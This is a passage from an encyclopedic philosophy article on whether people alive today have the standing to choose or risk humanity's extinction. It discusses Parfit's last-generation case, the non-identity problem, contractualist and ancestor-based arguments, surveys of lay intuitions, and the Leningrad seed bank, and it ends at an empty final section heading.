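# Whether people alive today may make decisions that could end humanity

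## What it means to have the standing to decide for people not yet born

Whether people alive today may make decisions that could end humanity is a question in moral and political philosophy. It concerns extinction-level decisions, which are choices that end humanity or knowingly add a real chance of ending it. For most of history, nobody had such a choice. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that all earlier ethics had taken the presence of human beings in the world for granted, and that modern technology had given people a duty to secure it.

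Jonas also considered whether present people and their near descendants may accept happiness for themselves in exchange for the non-existence of everyone later. He thought not, but he conceded that logic alone could not rule it out, since a generation that makes this trade does not contradict itself. The duty to keep humanity going therefore needed another basis, and he called its ultimate grounding metaphysical.

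### Badness, wronging and entitlement

The offer raises three separate questions: whether it would be bad if humanity ended, whether the people who accepted the offer would wrong anyone, and whether they had the standing to accept it.

The best-known argument that extinction would be bad is that a vast number of people who would have had good lives would never live. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) set out this argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. On this view, ending humanity would be, in the words of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some philosophers agree that extinction would be bad but doubt that adding up lives explains why. Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may hold more net happiness than a utopia, so the total cannot explain why losing the utopia would be terrible and losing the dystopia would not (*Philosophical Quarterly*; abstract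 published by Queen's University). Samuel Scheffler finds part of the badness in the effect on people already alive. Many of the projects they value presuppose that others will come after them, and the prospect of extinction would undermine those projects now (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intergenerational Justice*).

None of this settles the other two questions. If an asteroid ended humanity, the outcome could be as bad as any, but nobody would have wronged anybody. A person can also make an excellent decision that she was not entitled to make. For example, a trustee holds money for a child under a deed that permits only a savings account. She moves it into a sound, diversified fund, and the child comes of age richer than he would have been. It was a good investment decision. She may have wronged him by treating his money as her own, or perhaps someone who has only gained has nothing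 to complain of. Either way, she was not entitled to make the decision.

The trustee lacked standing to decide, which is the moral entitlement to make a decision that falls on others. Whether the decision is a good one is a separate question. Political philosophers make a similar distinction using the word "legitimacy". A decision is legitimate when the people who made it were entitled to make it, and made it in a way that those bound by it have reason to accept. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, connects the two ideas by treating legitimacy as a matter of a ruling organisation's "standing to exercise its authority and power". Standing belongs to the person or body that decides, while legitimacy belongs to the decision, so a government entitled to decide a matter can still make an illegitimate decision if it decides through fraud.

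Legitimacy also differs from justice and from popularity. Philip Pettit, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can therefore be one without the other. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's faith in their rulers. That faith helps explain why people obey, but they can have it in rulers who have no right to rule.

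Two other uses of "standing" cause confusion. "Moral standing" often means moral status, the property of counting morally in one's own right. Meijers (2018) uses the phrase this way in *Justice Between Generations* when he asks whether future people can have moral standing. A newborn baby has moral status but no standing to decide anything. Legal standing is the right to bring a particular case before a judge.

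### Choosing, risking and who takes part

In Jonas's trade, as described above, everybody takes part and the result is certain, which is true of few real decisions. Someone who chooses extinction wants it or accepts it as a consequence of pursuing something else. Someone who risks it usually hopes to avoid it, and may have good odds of doing so. That difference lowers the expected loss, but it doesn't settle whether they are entitled to take the risk, just as good odds don't by themselves entitle a trustee to bet a child's money. Imposing the risk may itself be wrong. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on intergenerational justice, argues that creating or speeding up a mechanism of extinction undermines human security, and with it the goods people need for lives of value, even if extinction never happens.

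It also matters how many people take part in the choice. The No Complainants Claim, which Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, is that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. If everyone alive freely chose extinction, the claim seems to imply that the choice would not be wrong, since the living agreed and nobody would come after them. A cabinet, a general or a board of directors that decided for billions of others could not use this defence, because those people exist, never agreed and can complain.

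Finally, a decision can either make later lives worse or prevent them. In Meijers's example of the first, Ben gives dangerous toys to a friend who plans to conceive soon, and so risks harming her future child, who would have been better off without them. Jonas distinguished the two effects in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), in a passage that Harper's published in English in 2007 as *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations*. He wrote that later people may hold even distant ancestors responsible for the conditions they live in, but can hold only their own parents responsible for the fact that they exist. His argument starts from the premise that later people "will in any event be present", which would be false if humanity went extinct.

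### The non-identity problem

Ben's gift harms a child who would have existed anyway, but most decisions with long-term effects also change which people come to exist. Who exists depends on which egg meets which sperm, and therefore on who conceives with whom and when. Ordinary policies change all of this. The European Commission found in 2014 that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

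This fact creates the non-identity problem: an act that changes who will exist seems to leave none of those people worse off than they would have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated it with a community that uses up its resources. In Meijers's version, a society must choose between two policies. Under Savings, people living in 400 years will have good lives. Depletion maintains living standards for 300 years, but everyone alive in 400 years will have a life barely worth living.

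Suppose a good life scores 80 and a barely worthwhile one scores 5. In 400 years, the typical life will score 80 under Savings but only 5 under Depletion. Depletion looks clearly worse, yet it leaves no particular person worse off. Take Dana, who lives at that time under Depletion, with a life that scores 5. If the society had chosen Savings, her ancestors would have met different partners or conceived at different times, and someone else, Sam, would have been born instead, with a life that scores 80. Dana cannot say that Savings would have been better for her, because she would never have existed. Nor does Sam have a complaint under Depletion, since Sam is never born. The same reasoning applies to everyone else alive in that year.

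On a person-affecting view, an act is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. Philosophers who start from this view seem forced to conclude that Depletion is not wrong. Parfit expressed the underlying intuition as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* records a related idea from Jan Narveson, that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

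The view can be softened. In its strong form, an act harms Dana only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A weak form replaces that comparison with a threshold, so that Depletion harms Dana if it brings her into a life below the level that anyone ought to have. Parfit came to favour a wide principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, whether or not the two outcomes benefit the same people.

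The alternative is an impersonal view, on which one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no particular person. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing. It implies that Depletion is wrong, provided that the two populations are similar in size. Its best-known problem is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

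All of these views were developed largely to handle futures in which people exist. Under a third policy, Ending, the present generation lives well and nobody is alive in 400 years.

| View | Depletion instead of Savings | Ending instead of Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Strong person-affecting | No objection on behalf of later people | No objection on behalf of later people |
| Weak person-affecting (threshold) | Harms anyone whose life falls below the threshold | No objection on behalf of later people |
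| Wide person-affecting | In one way worse, because people benefit less | In one way worse, because those who would have lived get no benefit |
| Impersonal (total wellbeing) | Worse | Worse, if the lives lost would have been good on the whole |

The threshold view preserves many ordinary duties to future generations but provides no argument against extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice, which defends a view of this kind, acknowledges that an account based on the rights of future people may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to one with no people. Awkwardly, this implies that a generation wrongs its successors if it leaves them a poor world, but not if it ensures that they never exist.

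An objection to Ending made on behalf of the people who would have lived must therefore rely on the wide principle or an impersonal view, which may be closer than they look. David Heyd, quoted by Meijers, argues that the wide principle turns into an impersonal view, because the only reason to prefer the happier child is that the world will contain more happiness. If Heyd is right, an opponent of extinction can say that the world would be worse without later people, but not that preventing their existence would wrong them.

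The non-identity problem also applies to gambles. If a generation risks extinction and survives, many later people will exist only because events went as they did, and on the strong view they have no complaint so long as their lives are worth living. If the gamble fails, no later people exist. Either way, the gamblers are not accountable to the people whose existence depended on the result.

### Grounds for denying standing

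Anyone who thinks that people alive today lack the standing to end humanity, or to gamble with its survival, has to say why. The possible grounds are that doing so would wrong future people, that it would wrong past people, or that those making the decision have no authority over other people now alive.

If extinction would wrong future people, then those who choose it dispose of something that is not wholly theirs, much as the trustee did. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that it would wrong them. She argues that wronging someone means failing to take that person's interests into account, and that a person whom nobody creates bears no burden and so has no position from which to object. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that she counts only burdens, although people also have an interest in benefits. Following Parfit's last paper, they hold that existence can be good for a person without being better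 for her than never existing, and that failing to provide that good can wrong her. An obvious objection is that every child whom nobody conceives would then have a grievance. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims need not be equivalent to those of people who already exist. This makes the objection less serious but leaves open how much the claims could weigh against the wishes of the living.

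In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even an extinction that everyone alive agreed to would wrong past people who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument seems to avoid the non-identity problem, since the dead have fixed identities. Finneron-Burns doubts that it does, objecting in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it depends on an unsupported assumption that existence benefits those who receive it. If she is right, the argument relies on the same disputed premise as the case for a wrong to future people. Other philosophers have proposed that those now alive owe past and present people a duty not to wilfully destroy valuable inherited goods, or the practices on which people's long-term projects depend. This duty does not require future people to have any rights.

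Lack of authority over the living is a separate ground for objection, and the non-identity problem does not affect it. People who would die in an extinction already exist, and most of them would be worse off in the ordinary sense. John Locke held that no one can come under another's political power "without his own consent", and that even with consent, an authority that set aside natural law could not be legitimate. Joseph Raz's account depends less on consent. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act better on the reasons they already have, so a government or a body of experts could claim standing because it judges better than the public does. It would have to show that its judgement was better on this matter, and there is no record of past human extinctions to use as evidence.

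A third objection is that the people whose agreement is needed may not have given it. The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle to everyone whom the decision rules. Under either principle, a small group that risks everyone's life would have to consult a great many other people. Unlike the other two objections, this one might be removed by agreement. If every living person freely consented, nobody would be imposing extinction on anyone else now alive, and any remaining objection would have to be made on behalf of the unborn or the dead.

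## A unanimous choice to be the last generation

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagined a case in which every living person consents. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. "Everyone chooses to live these long lives," and human history ends after the last of them dies. Parfit asked whether that would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly, but not whether they were entitled to make the choice.

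Parfit's case leaves out most of what makes extinction horrifying. In a nuclear war, people die early and against their will, which is enough to condemn whoever starts it. In Parfit's case, nobody is killed, everyone agrees to the choice, and everyone lives about twelve times as long as usual. Extinction is also certain, rather than a risk people take in the hope of living longer. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them, which is the difference Parfit's case isolates.

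### The argument that nobody can complain

Parfit expected two groups to see nothing wrong with the choice. Pessimists think that most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to have children. He found this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thought that later people would be able to prevent most suffering. Optimists think that most lives are worth living, but they accept the strong person-affecting view, and the choice seems worse for no one.

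1. An act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs.
2. The choice wrongs nobody now alive, because everyone alive makes it freely.
3. The choice wrongs nobody in the future, because there will be nobody in the future.
4. The choice wrongs nobody who has already died.
5. Therefore, the choice is not wrong.

The first premise is what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, and the other premises apply it to Parfit's case. The claim permits fewer acts than the strong person-affecting view, because it allows that people can wrong someone, such as a dead person, without making him worse off. Kaczmarek and Beard reject the fourth premise because they think the choice would wrong ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity. The conclusion is only about whether the choice is wrong, so a person could accept it and still think the end of humanity would be a disaster.

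One case in Parfit's essay looks like a counterexample to the first premise, although he did not present it as one. Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a good life but die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say whom she wrongs, because her child has a life well worth living and could not have had a longer one. Parfit compares her with Sarah, who can only have children who would die at forty. Most people think Sarah may have a child, which suggests that she does not wrong that child, and Clare treats her own child the same way. If Clare still acts wrongly, it must be because of the other child she could have had, and an act can be wrong without wronging anyone.

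The philosopher David Boonin accepts the opposite conclusion. As Parfit reads him, acts like Clare's make things go worse but are not wrong, much as many people think it is not wrong to keep a small sum that would have saved a distant child's life. Parfit replied that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and the agent could instead have done something that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw. Clare's choice to conceive now fits that description if she would lose nothing by waiting.

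The last generation's choice doesn't fit it. To live ordinary lives and have children, they would each give up about nine hundred years of life. Parfit said he was not discussing how much morality can demand of people, but his own case depends on it. Clare's case is also about which child to have, whereas the last generation is deciding whether to have any. Most people don't think a couple who decide against having children have done anything wrong.

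Parfit granted that the No Complainants Claim has psychological and moral force. He replied that avoiding complaints is only part of morality. People who come into existence with good lives have reason to be grateful, and someone who cares only about avoiding complaints can succeed by doing nothing. He allowed that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude, but he thought the difference was one of degree. This reply is weaker than he needed, since passing up a chance to earn somebody's gratitude is not usually wrong. He wrote that he would return to the claim, but he submitted the draft unfinished on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. His editor notes that the promised discussion is missing.

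### What each person could reasonably reject

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a position close to the one Parfit resisted. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Scanlon limits the grounds for rejecting a principle in two ways. The grounds must be some individual's own reasons, and they cannot be impersonal values, such as the thought that the universe would be poorer without humanity.

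Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong: millions of people would never exist, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, which are harms to existing people. The loss of civilisation does not count because it is impersonal. A historian may be distressed that nobody will read her books, but then her complaint is about the distress the prospect causes her.

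The contractualist test seems to permit the choice in Parfit's case, provided it was informed and free. Nobody dies early. Some people may grieve for the children they will not have, but they chose the long life knowing they would have none.

That result depends on leaving out the people who would have lived. Finneron-Burns leaves them out mainly because someone who never exists bears no burden. One reply, which Beard and Kaczmarek trace to Kumar (2018), is that people can wrong others without burdening them. For example, a driver who races past a school may wrong the children crossing the road even if by luck he misses them all. Finneron-Burns accepts that there can be wrongs without harm, but only where there is a standpoint (a set of characteristics and interests) that an actual person could occupy. A child crossing a road has such a standpoint, but she denies that a person who is never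 created has one.

Other philosophers treat never existing as equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On this view, someone who could have had a good life loses by never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek think this would make ethics unworkable. Almost everything people do affects who will exist, so almost every principle would give someone who never exists a strong reason to reject it.

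They rely instead on Parfit's claim that existence can be good for the person who exists, and consider the outcome in which a person exists and is glad to be alive. Her reasons in that outcome count against a principle under which she would never have existed, so nobody has to speak for a non-existent person.

Finneron-Burns's second argument is that existence is not an interest, because a person must exist before she can have any interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that if someone knowingly creates a child whose life is worse than nothing, that child seems to have a complaint about being created, even though she had no interests beforehand. So the fact that interests require existence cannot, on its own, rule out complaints about creation.

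This works against the argument as Finneron-Burns states it, but the two children still differ, because the miserable child exists and can complain, while the happy child is never conceived. Parfit argued that nobody can plausibly hold that a terrible life harms the person who lives it but a good life does not benefit them. The No Complainants Claim also withstands that argument, because its defender can agree that existence is a benefit and deny only that anyone exists to be wronged when it is withheld.

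Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to change her mind, and they call the exclusion of possible people a legitimate position, though one of several open to a contractualist. If their reply succeeds, it shows that the last generation wrongs the people who would have lived, not only that the outcome is bad. The last generation may still have the authority to make the choice, depending on how much the claims of those possible people weigh against the claims of the living. Beard and Kaczmarek leave that question open.

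### The number and value of future lives

An opponent of the choice can appeal to the size of the loss without identifying anyone who is harmed. If eight billion people each live for a thousand years, they have eight trillion years of life between them. A population that stays at eight billion, with new people replacing those who die, would have the same total over a thousand years. So if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than a thousand years, at about its present size and with lives as good, the choice leaves less good life in total.

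Humanity could last far longer. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an estimate, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers conservative, that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. At eighty years each, those lives would contain about a hundred thousand times as much life as the last generation would enjoy. Parfit made a similar comparison using the wide person-affecting principle. He argued that the long lives would probably be far less good for the people who chose them than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would have come later. He concluded that the choice would probably make things go very much worse, and would be wrong.

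Beard and Kaczmarek distinguish two versions of the argument from numbers. In the first, future lives matter because of the wellbeing they contain, and each good life adds as much value as the one before. In the second, future lives contribute to many things that different moral theories value, so even a person who gives those theories only some credence should be moved by the scale of the loss. The second version requires less initial agreement, but it gives a great deal of influence to theories that a person may think are probably false.

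Frick responds to both versions by defending what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Road safety provides some support for this intuition. The people saved by a new crossing will have descendants whose total wellbeing is much greater than their own, yet nobody counts those descendants when deciding whether to build the crossing. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that people ignore the descendants because they know so little about them. They point out that people do count effects on those not yet conceived when the purpose is to help them, as with research to prevent inherited disabilities.

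The argument from numbers also depends on the future being good. Parfit was less sure of this than his last essay suggests. In the final section of the last book he published in his lifetime, which Mogensen discusses, he asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, but his discussion was brief and inconclusive.

If the future would be good, the argument shows that extinction would be bad, perhaps enormously so. To show that the choice is wrong, it also needs the premise that people must give up nine hundred years of life to prevent such a loss. A utilitarian will accept that premise, but many others will find it too demanding. The argument does not show that the last generation lacked the authority to choose. Few people would say that a couple need permission to stay childless because they might have had many happy descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek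 themselves note a widespread feeling that no moral considerations could require people who do not want children to have them.

### The value of humanity and of what it does

Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that people who never exist have no claim to be created, but he still thinks extinction would be wrong. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable in itself as well as for what it does for individual people. Mogensen groups him with philosophers who stress conserving valuable things that already exist.

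Conserving something differs from producing as much of it as possible. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want the largest number of speakers. If humanity is valuable in this way, ten million people might preserve it about as well as ten billion. Parfit's last generation would then have to do much less than under the argument from numbers. A small minority could decline the treatment and have children while everyone else lived for a thousand years. Nobody in particular would have a duty to join that minority, so if nobody did, the generation would have failed collectively to make sure that somebody did.

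If humanity has final value, its extinction is bad, even when it is worse for no one. If people also have a duty to preserve things of final value, the choice is wrong and the No Complainants Claim is false. It is less clear that the last generation lacks the authority to make the choice. A collector who burns a Vermeer she owns does something wrong, but people disagree about whether she has the right to do it. The painting's great value does not resolve that disagreement, which is about what ownership permits.

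James Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), opposes views that add the value of humanity itself to the value of future lives. He grants their initial appeal but argues that they inevitably face conflicts involving the added value. Such a conflict could arise if humanity survived but almost everyone suffered. The value of humanity itself would then favour its continued survival, while people's welfare would not.

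Owen Clifton examines a related proposal, that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. According to the abstract published by Queen's University, he finds that this view faces objections like those to the utilitarian one, and that they are harder to answer. One applies Narveson's point about making happy people to rationality. There is reason to teach a child to think, but that is not a reason to create a child who will think. If Clifton is right, the end of rational activity does not even explain why extinction would be bad, so it cannot make the last generation's choice wrong or take away their authority to make it. He does not conclude that extinction would be acceptable, but recommends that critics of the utilitarian view investigate another alternative.

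*Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. This idea is hard to apply to Parfit's case, since the last generation has a thousand years to finish. Longer lives might even help, if one person can spend six centuries on a problem that would otherwise pass through twenty careers. The idea gives a reason to regret extinction, but that reason weakens as the work gets done. It seems to show at most that extinction would be bad, and only while something important remains unfinished.

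### What successors do for the living

Scheffler's argument concerns people who do exist, whose projects often presuppose that others will come after them. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) gives examples. Medical researchers and political activists often work towards goals that may not be achieved in their lifetimes. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion get some of their meaning from being part of a continuing history. Other activities are valuable partly because they pass on wisdom and traditions.

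A thousand-year life would change some of these examples. A cancer researcher could expect to see the cure herself, and a political campaigner might live under the constitution he had fought for. But people would still lose the chance to pass things on to a new generation. Within about twenty years the youngest people would have grown up, and nobody would ever teach a child to read again. People who had looked forward to handing on a craft or a faith would have no one to receive it.

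This could make the choice bad for the people who make it, and perhaps foolish. But the loss falls on them, and people are generally entitled to accept a loss in return for something they want more. Scheffler's argument therefore doesn't show that a unanimous choice would wrong anyone or exceed the choosers' authority. The argument is stronger if someone dissents. If others deprive a person of the successors she wants, she loses part of what gave her life its point, and she is alive to complain about it.

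### How people judge extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested some of the intuitions behind these arguments on a sample of 183 people in the United States. They found that 78 per cent judged human extinction to be bad. Participants gave an average of 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it. They were close to neutral (4.45) on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

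The researchers then tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad, using a comparison adapted from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants which step was greater, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. The second step involves fewer deaths, but only it ends humanity, so a person who judges it greater seems to care a good deal about the lost future.

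They ran the comparison with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Some participants saw the basic version, and others saw one of four variations. In the animal version, the catastrophe struck zebras. In the sterilisation version, it left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children and killed nobody. A third variation reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth described that future as long and better than today in every conceivable way. The students saw only the basic version or the fourth variation. The table gives the share who judged the step to extinction to be greater, among those who gave the expected ranking.

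| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, and give little thought to the long-term future unless something prompts them. The sterilisation version is the closest to Parfit's case. Removing the deaths doubled the share of people in Britain who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was the greater one, but in the United States the increase was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Even in Britain, slightly more than half thought the step to 80 per cent was greater. This may reflect the serious harm that involuntary sterilisation does to the people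 who suffer it, rather than indifference to the future. Parfit's people, by contrast, choose to give up having children, and they get nine hundred years in return.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. In two American samples, 69 per cent of 185 people and 66 per cent of 251 said it would, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in a Chinese sample. Between 6 and 9 per cent of each sample thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, they judged even a painless extinction to be bad.

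None of these questions was about who may decide to end humanity. The answers about obligation are the most relevant, since people with a duty to prevent extinction can hardly be free to choose it. But Coleman and colleagues found that most participants pictured a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. A duty to prevent that might not include a duty to have children. Someone could also think that a peaceful extinction would be very bad but that people are entitled to choose it, just as many people think an adult may refuse life-saving treatment.

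The surveys are more useful as evidence about whether everyone would consent to extinction. If two thirds of people think extinction would be bad, unanimous agreement is unlikely. The surveys cannot show whether unanimous agreement would be enough to justify the choice.

### What unanimity can and cannot authorise

In Parfit's description, everyone chooses a long life, but they could all do so without agreeing to end humanity. Each of eight billion people might take the treatment believing that plenty of others would go on having children. Even someone who foresaw that humanity would end might reason that she could not keep it going alone, and so might as well live for a thousand years.

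For the choice to count as agreement to extinction, each person would have to know what everyone else was going to do and have the power to prevent extinction. One way to arrange this is a vote in which a single refusal blocks the treatment for everybody. Parfit's case allows such an arrangement but does not require it, and without something like it, the second premise of the No Complainants argument is doubtful.

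If the vote takes place and nobody refuses, nobody can object that others have imposed extinction on her. But people can waive only their own claims. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that those who would have lived have claims to existence, the living can't waive those claims, any more than two trustees can give away a child's money by agreeing with each other. Unanimity also doesn't reduce the value that Frick finds in humanity. If both views are mistaken and there are no other claims to consider, the last generation doesn't seem to usurp anyone's authority, because each person is entitled to decide whether to have children and all of them have decided the same way.

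One possible answer is that people together may lack a right that each of them has separately. Any farmer may take a bucket of water from a river, but the farmers together have no right to drain the river. That is because other people or creatures depend on the water, so the comparison assumes, and cannot establish, that somebody or something has a claim against the last generation.

Children are a more serious difficulty. On the day of the vote, some will be babies or toddlers, and others will have been conceived but not yet born. None of them can agree to anything, and the youngest will not turn eighteen for almost nineteen years. The adults cannot appeal to the non-identity problem here, because these children already exist, or soon will, whatever the vote decides.

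The adults could give the children the treatment anyway, and might argue that parents often consent to medical treatment for a child and that few treatments offer nine hundred extra years. This is a strong argument if the treatment works only in infancy. If it also works at eighteen, the parents don't need to decide, and parents are not ordinarily entitled to sterilise a healthy child for a benefit she could later choose or refuse for herself. On the contractualist test, she could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. She would be an existing person who had lost something important without being asked, and Finneron-Burns's argument gives no reason to exclude her complaint.

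Alternatively, the adults could wait and let each child decide after growing up. The vote would then settle only that the adults would have no more children, and a few thousand young people who refused the treatment might be enough to continue the species. The choice would become unanimous only when the youngest person had agreed.

Her agreement might not be very free. If she refused, she would grow old and die at about eighty, while her parents still had most of their thousand years ahead of them. She would also be raising children in a world where almost everyone else had stopped having them. The earlier voters could have preserved humanity by voting no, and everyone around them would have gone on living an ordinary life. By the time she decides, they have left that task to her and a few others, who would have to give up much more to do it.

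## Ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity

In September 1941 German troops surrounded Leningrad before the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry could get its seed collection out of the city. That winter the bread ration for office workers and dependants fell to 125 grams a day, about half of it bran, and the institute's staff went hungry in a building full of rice, wheat, maize and peas. According to Gastropod's *The Shocking True Story of the World’s First Seed Bank*, later generations of plant breeders have relied on the collection's genetic diversity to feed the world.

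Loskutov (2021), in *Деятельность ВИР им. Н.И. Вавилова в годы войны* (*Wartime Activities of the Vavilov Institute*), names many who died. Dmitry Ivanov, the head of the rice section, starved to death in his office on 9 January 1942, and his colleagues later found several thousand packets of rice seed there. Lydia Rodina, who looked after the oats, died that month in the room that held them. The potato curator, V. S. Lekhnovich, twice a day walked an hour and a half to the basement where he kept his tubers from freezing. The staff eventually ate a little of what they grew, about thirty sprouted peas each per day to ward off scurvy, but they preserved nearly all of some 6,000 potato samples through the siege.

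Loskutov writes that more than 20 specialists and scientists died, while the Science History Institute's *The Seeds of Starvation* counts nine scientists who died of hunger. Loskutov says they saved the collection for future generations, but he was writing in their institute's own journal eighty years later, so this is partly a tribute, and nobody can know what each of them had in mind.

The example of the siege comes from outside the philosophical debate, but it makes the debate's question concrete. If everyone now alive agreed to let humanity end, would they wrong Dmitry Ivanov?

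### How extinction could wrong the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard think a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong ancestors who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity". Their argument is for readers who accept the No Complainants Claim and so want to know whom such a decision would wrong.

They begin with an invented case, Liver Transplant, which they describe again in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, their reply to Finneron-Burns. Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, donates part of his liver to Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

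Jeff has been foolish, but he also seems to have wronged Michael. That is a little puzzling, because Michael loses the same ten years whatever Jeff does. But Jeff has changed how much good came of that loss. The Moral Worthwhileness Intuition is that a person can wrong a benefactor by making the benefactor's sacrifice less worthwhile than it could have been.

Kaczmarek and Beard turn the intuition into a principle they call the Unfinished Business Account. It covers supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond what duty requires. Suppose someone makes a great personal sacrifice to perform such an act, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the other person then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. Applied to extinction, the argument runs roughly as follows.

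1. Some past people made great sacrifices that morality did not require of them, reasonably judging that later people could achieve a greater good as a result.
2. Those who benefit from such a sacrifice wrong the person who made it if they fail to promote the good it made possible.
3. People now alive have benefited from these sacrifices.
4. Much of the good that the sacrifices made possible lies in the future, in good lives and achievements that have yet to happen.
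5. If people now alive chose extinction, that good would never come about.
6. Therefore, they would wrong the people who made the sacrifices, even if everyone alive agreed to the choice.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. If that premise is true, the consent of the living does not refute the argument, because the claim belongs to Ivanov and only he could have waived it.

Kaczmarek and Beard allow that an act can wrong someone in one respect and still be permissible on balance. Their original article set limits on what the living owe the dead, under which nobody can oblige others to accept a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. Obligations to the past should also be broadly in line with the long-term interests of the living, and with their idea of a good life, if those obligations are to settle a moral choice.

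These limits matter a great deal in Parfit's case, where people must turn down about nine hundred extra years of life if humanity is to continue. That is far more years than Ivanov gave up, but someone who refuses the treatment still lives to about eighty in reasonable comfort, whereas Ivanov starved. If the number of years given up is what counts, the sacrifices of the dead don't oblige anyone to refuse, and the argument is weakest when the living have the most to gain from extinction. A generation that got tired of having children would have much less of an excuse for letting humanity end.

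### Trust without an agreement

Kaczmarek and Beard argue that a person who makes a sacrifice for someone else's good entrusts the beneficiary with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. Finneron-Burns argues that there is no trust to betray, because trust requires a prior agreement and the living cannot make one with the dead. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. In her view, they have not betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to anything.

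Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but with adequate justification. They understand trust as an expectation that other people will do what they ought to do, which needs no agreement. The neighbours betray it by disregarding reasons that the gift created, regardless of the giver's wishes. Their justification is that putting the money into a college fund would mean giving up a kitchen they badly want, which may be more than the giver can ask of them. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that "trust" may be the wrong word for this attitude.

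On Kaczmarek and Beard's reading of the case, the money now belongs to the neighbours. They have reasons to spend it on their children, and they may wrong the giver if they don't, but the decision is theirs. A trustee who holds a child's money under a deed, by contrast, may not use it as she likes. If the living stand to their ancestors as the neighbours stand to the giver, then choosing extinction might wrong Ivanov and still be a choice they had standing to make. To show that the living lack standing, Kaczmarek and Beard would need a sense of trust closer to the legal one, which limits what the recipient may do, but they give up that sense in replying to Finneron-Burns.

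### How much is enough

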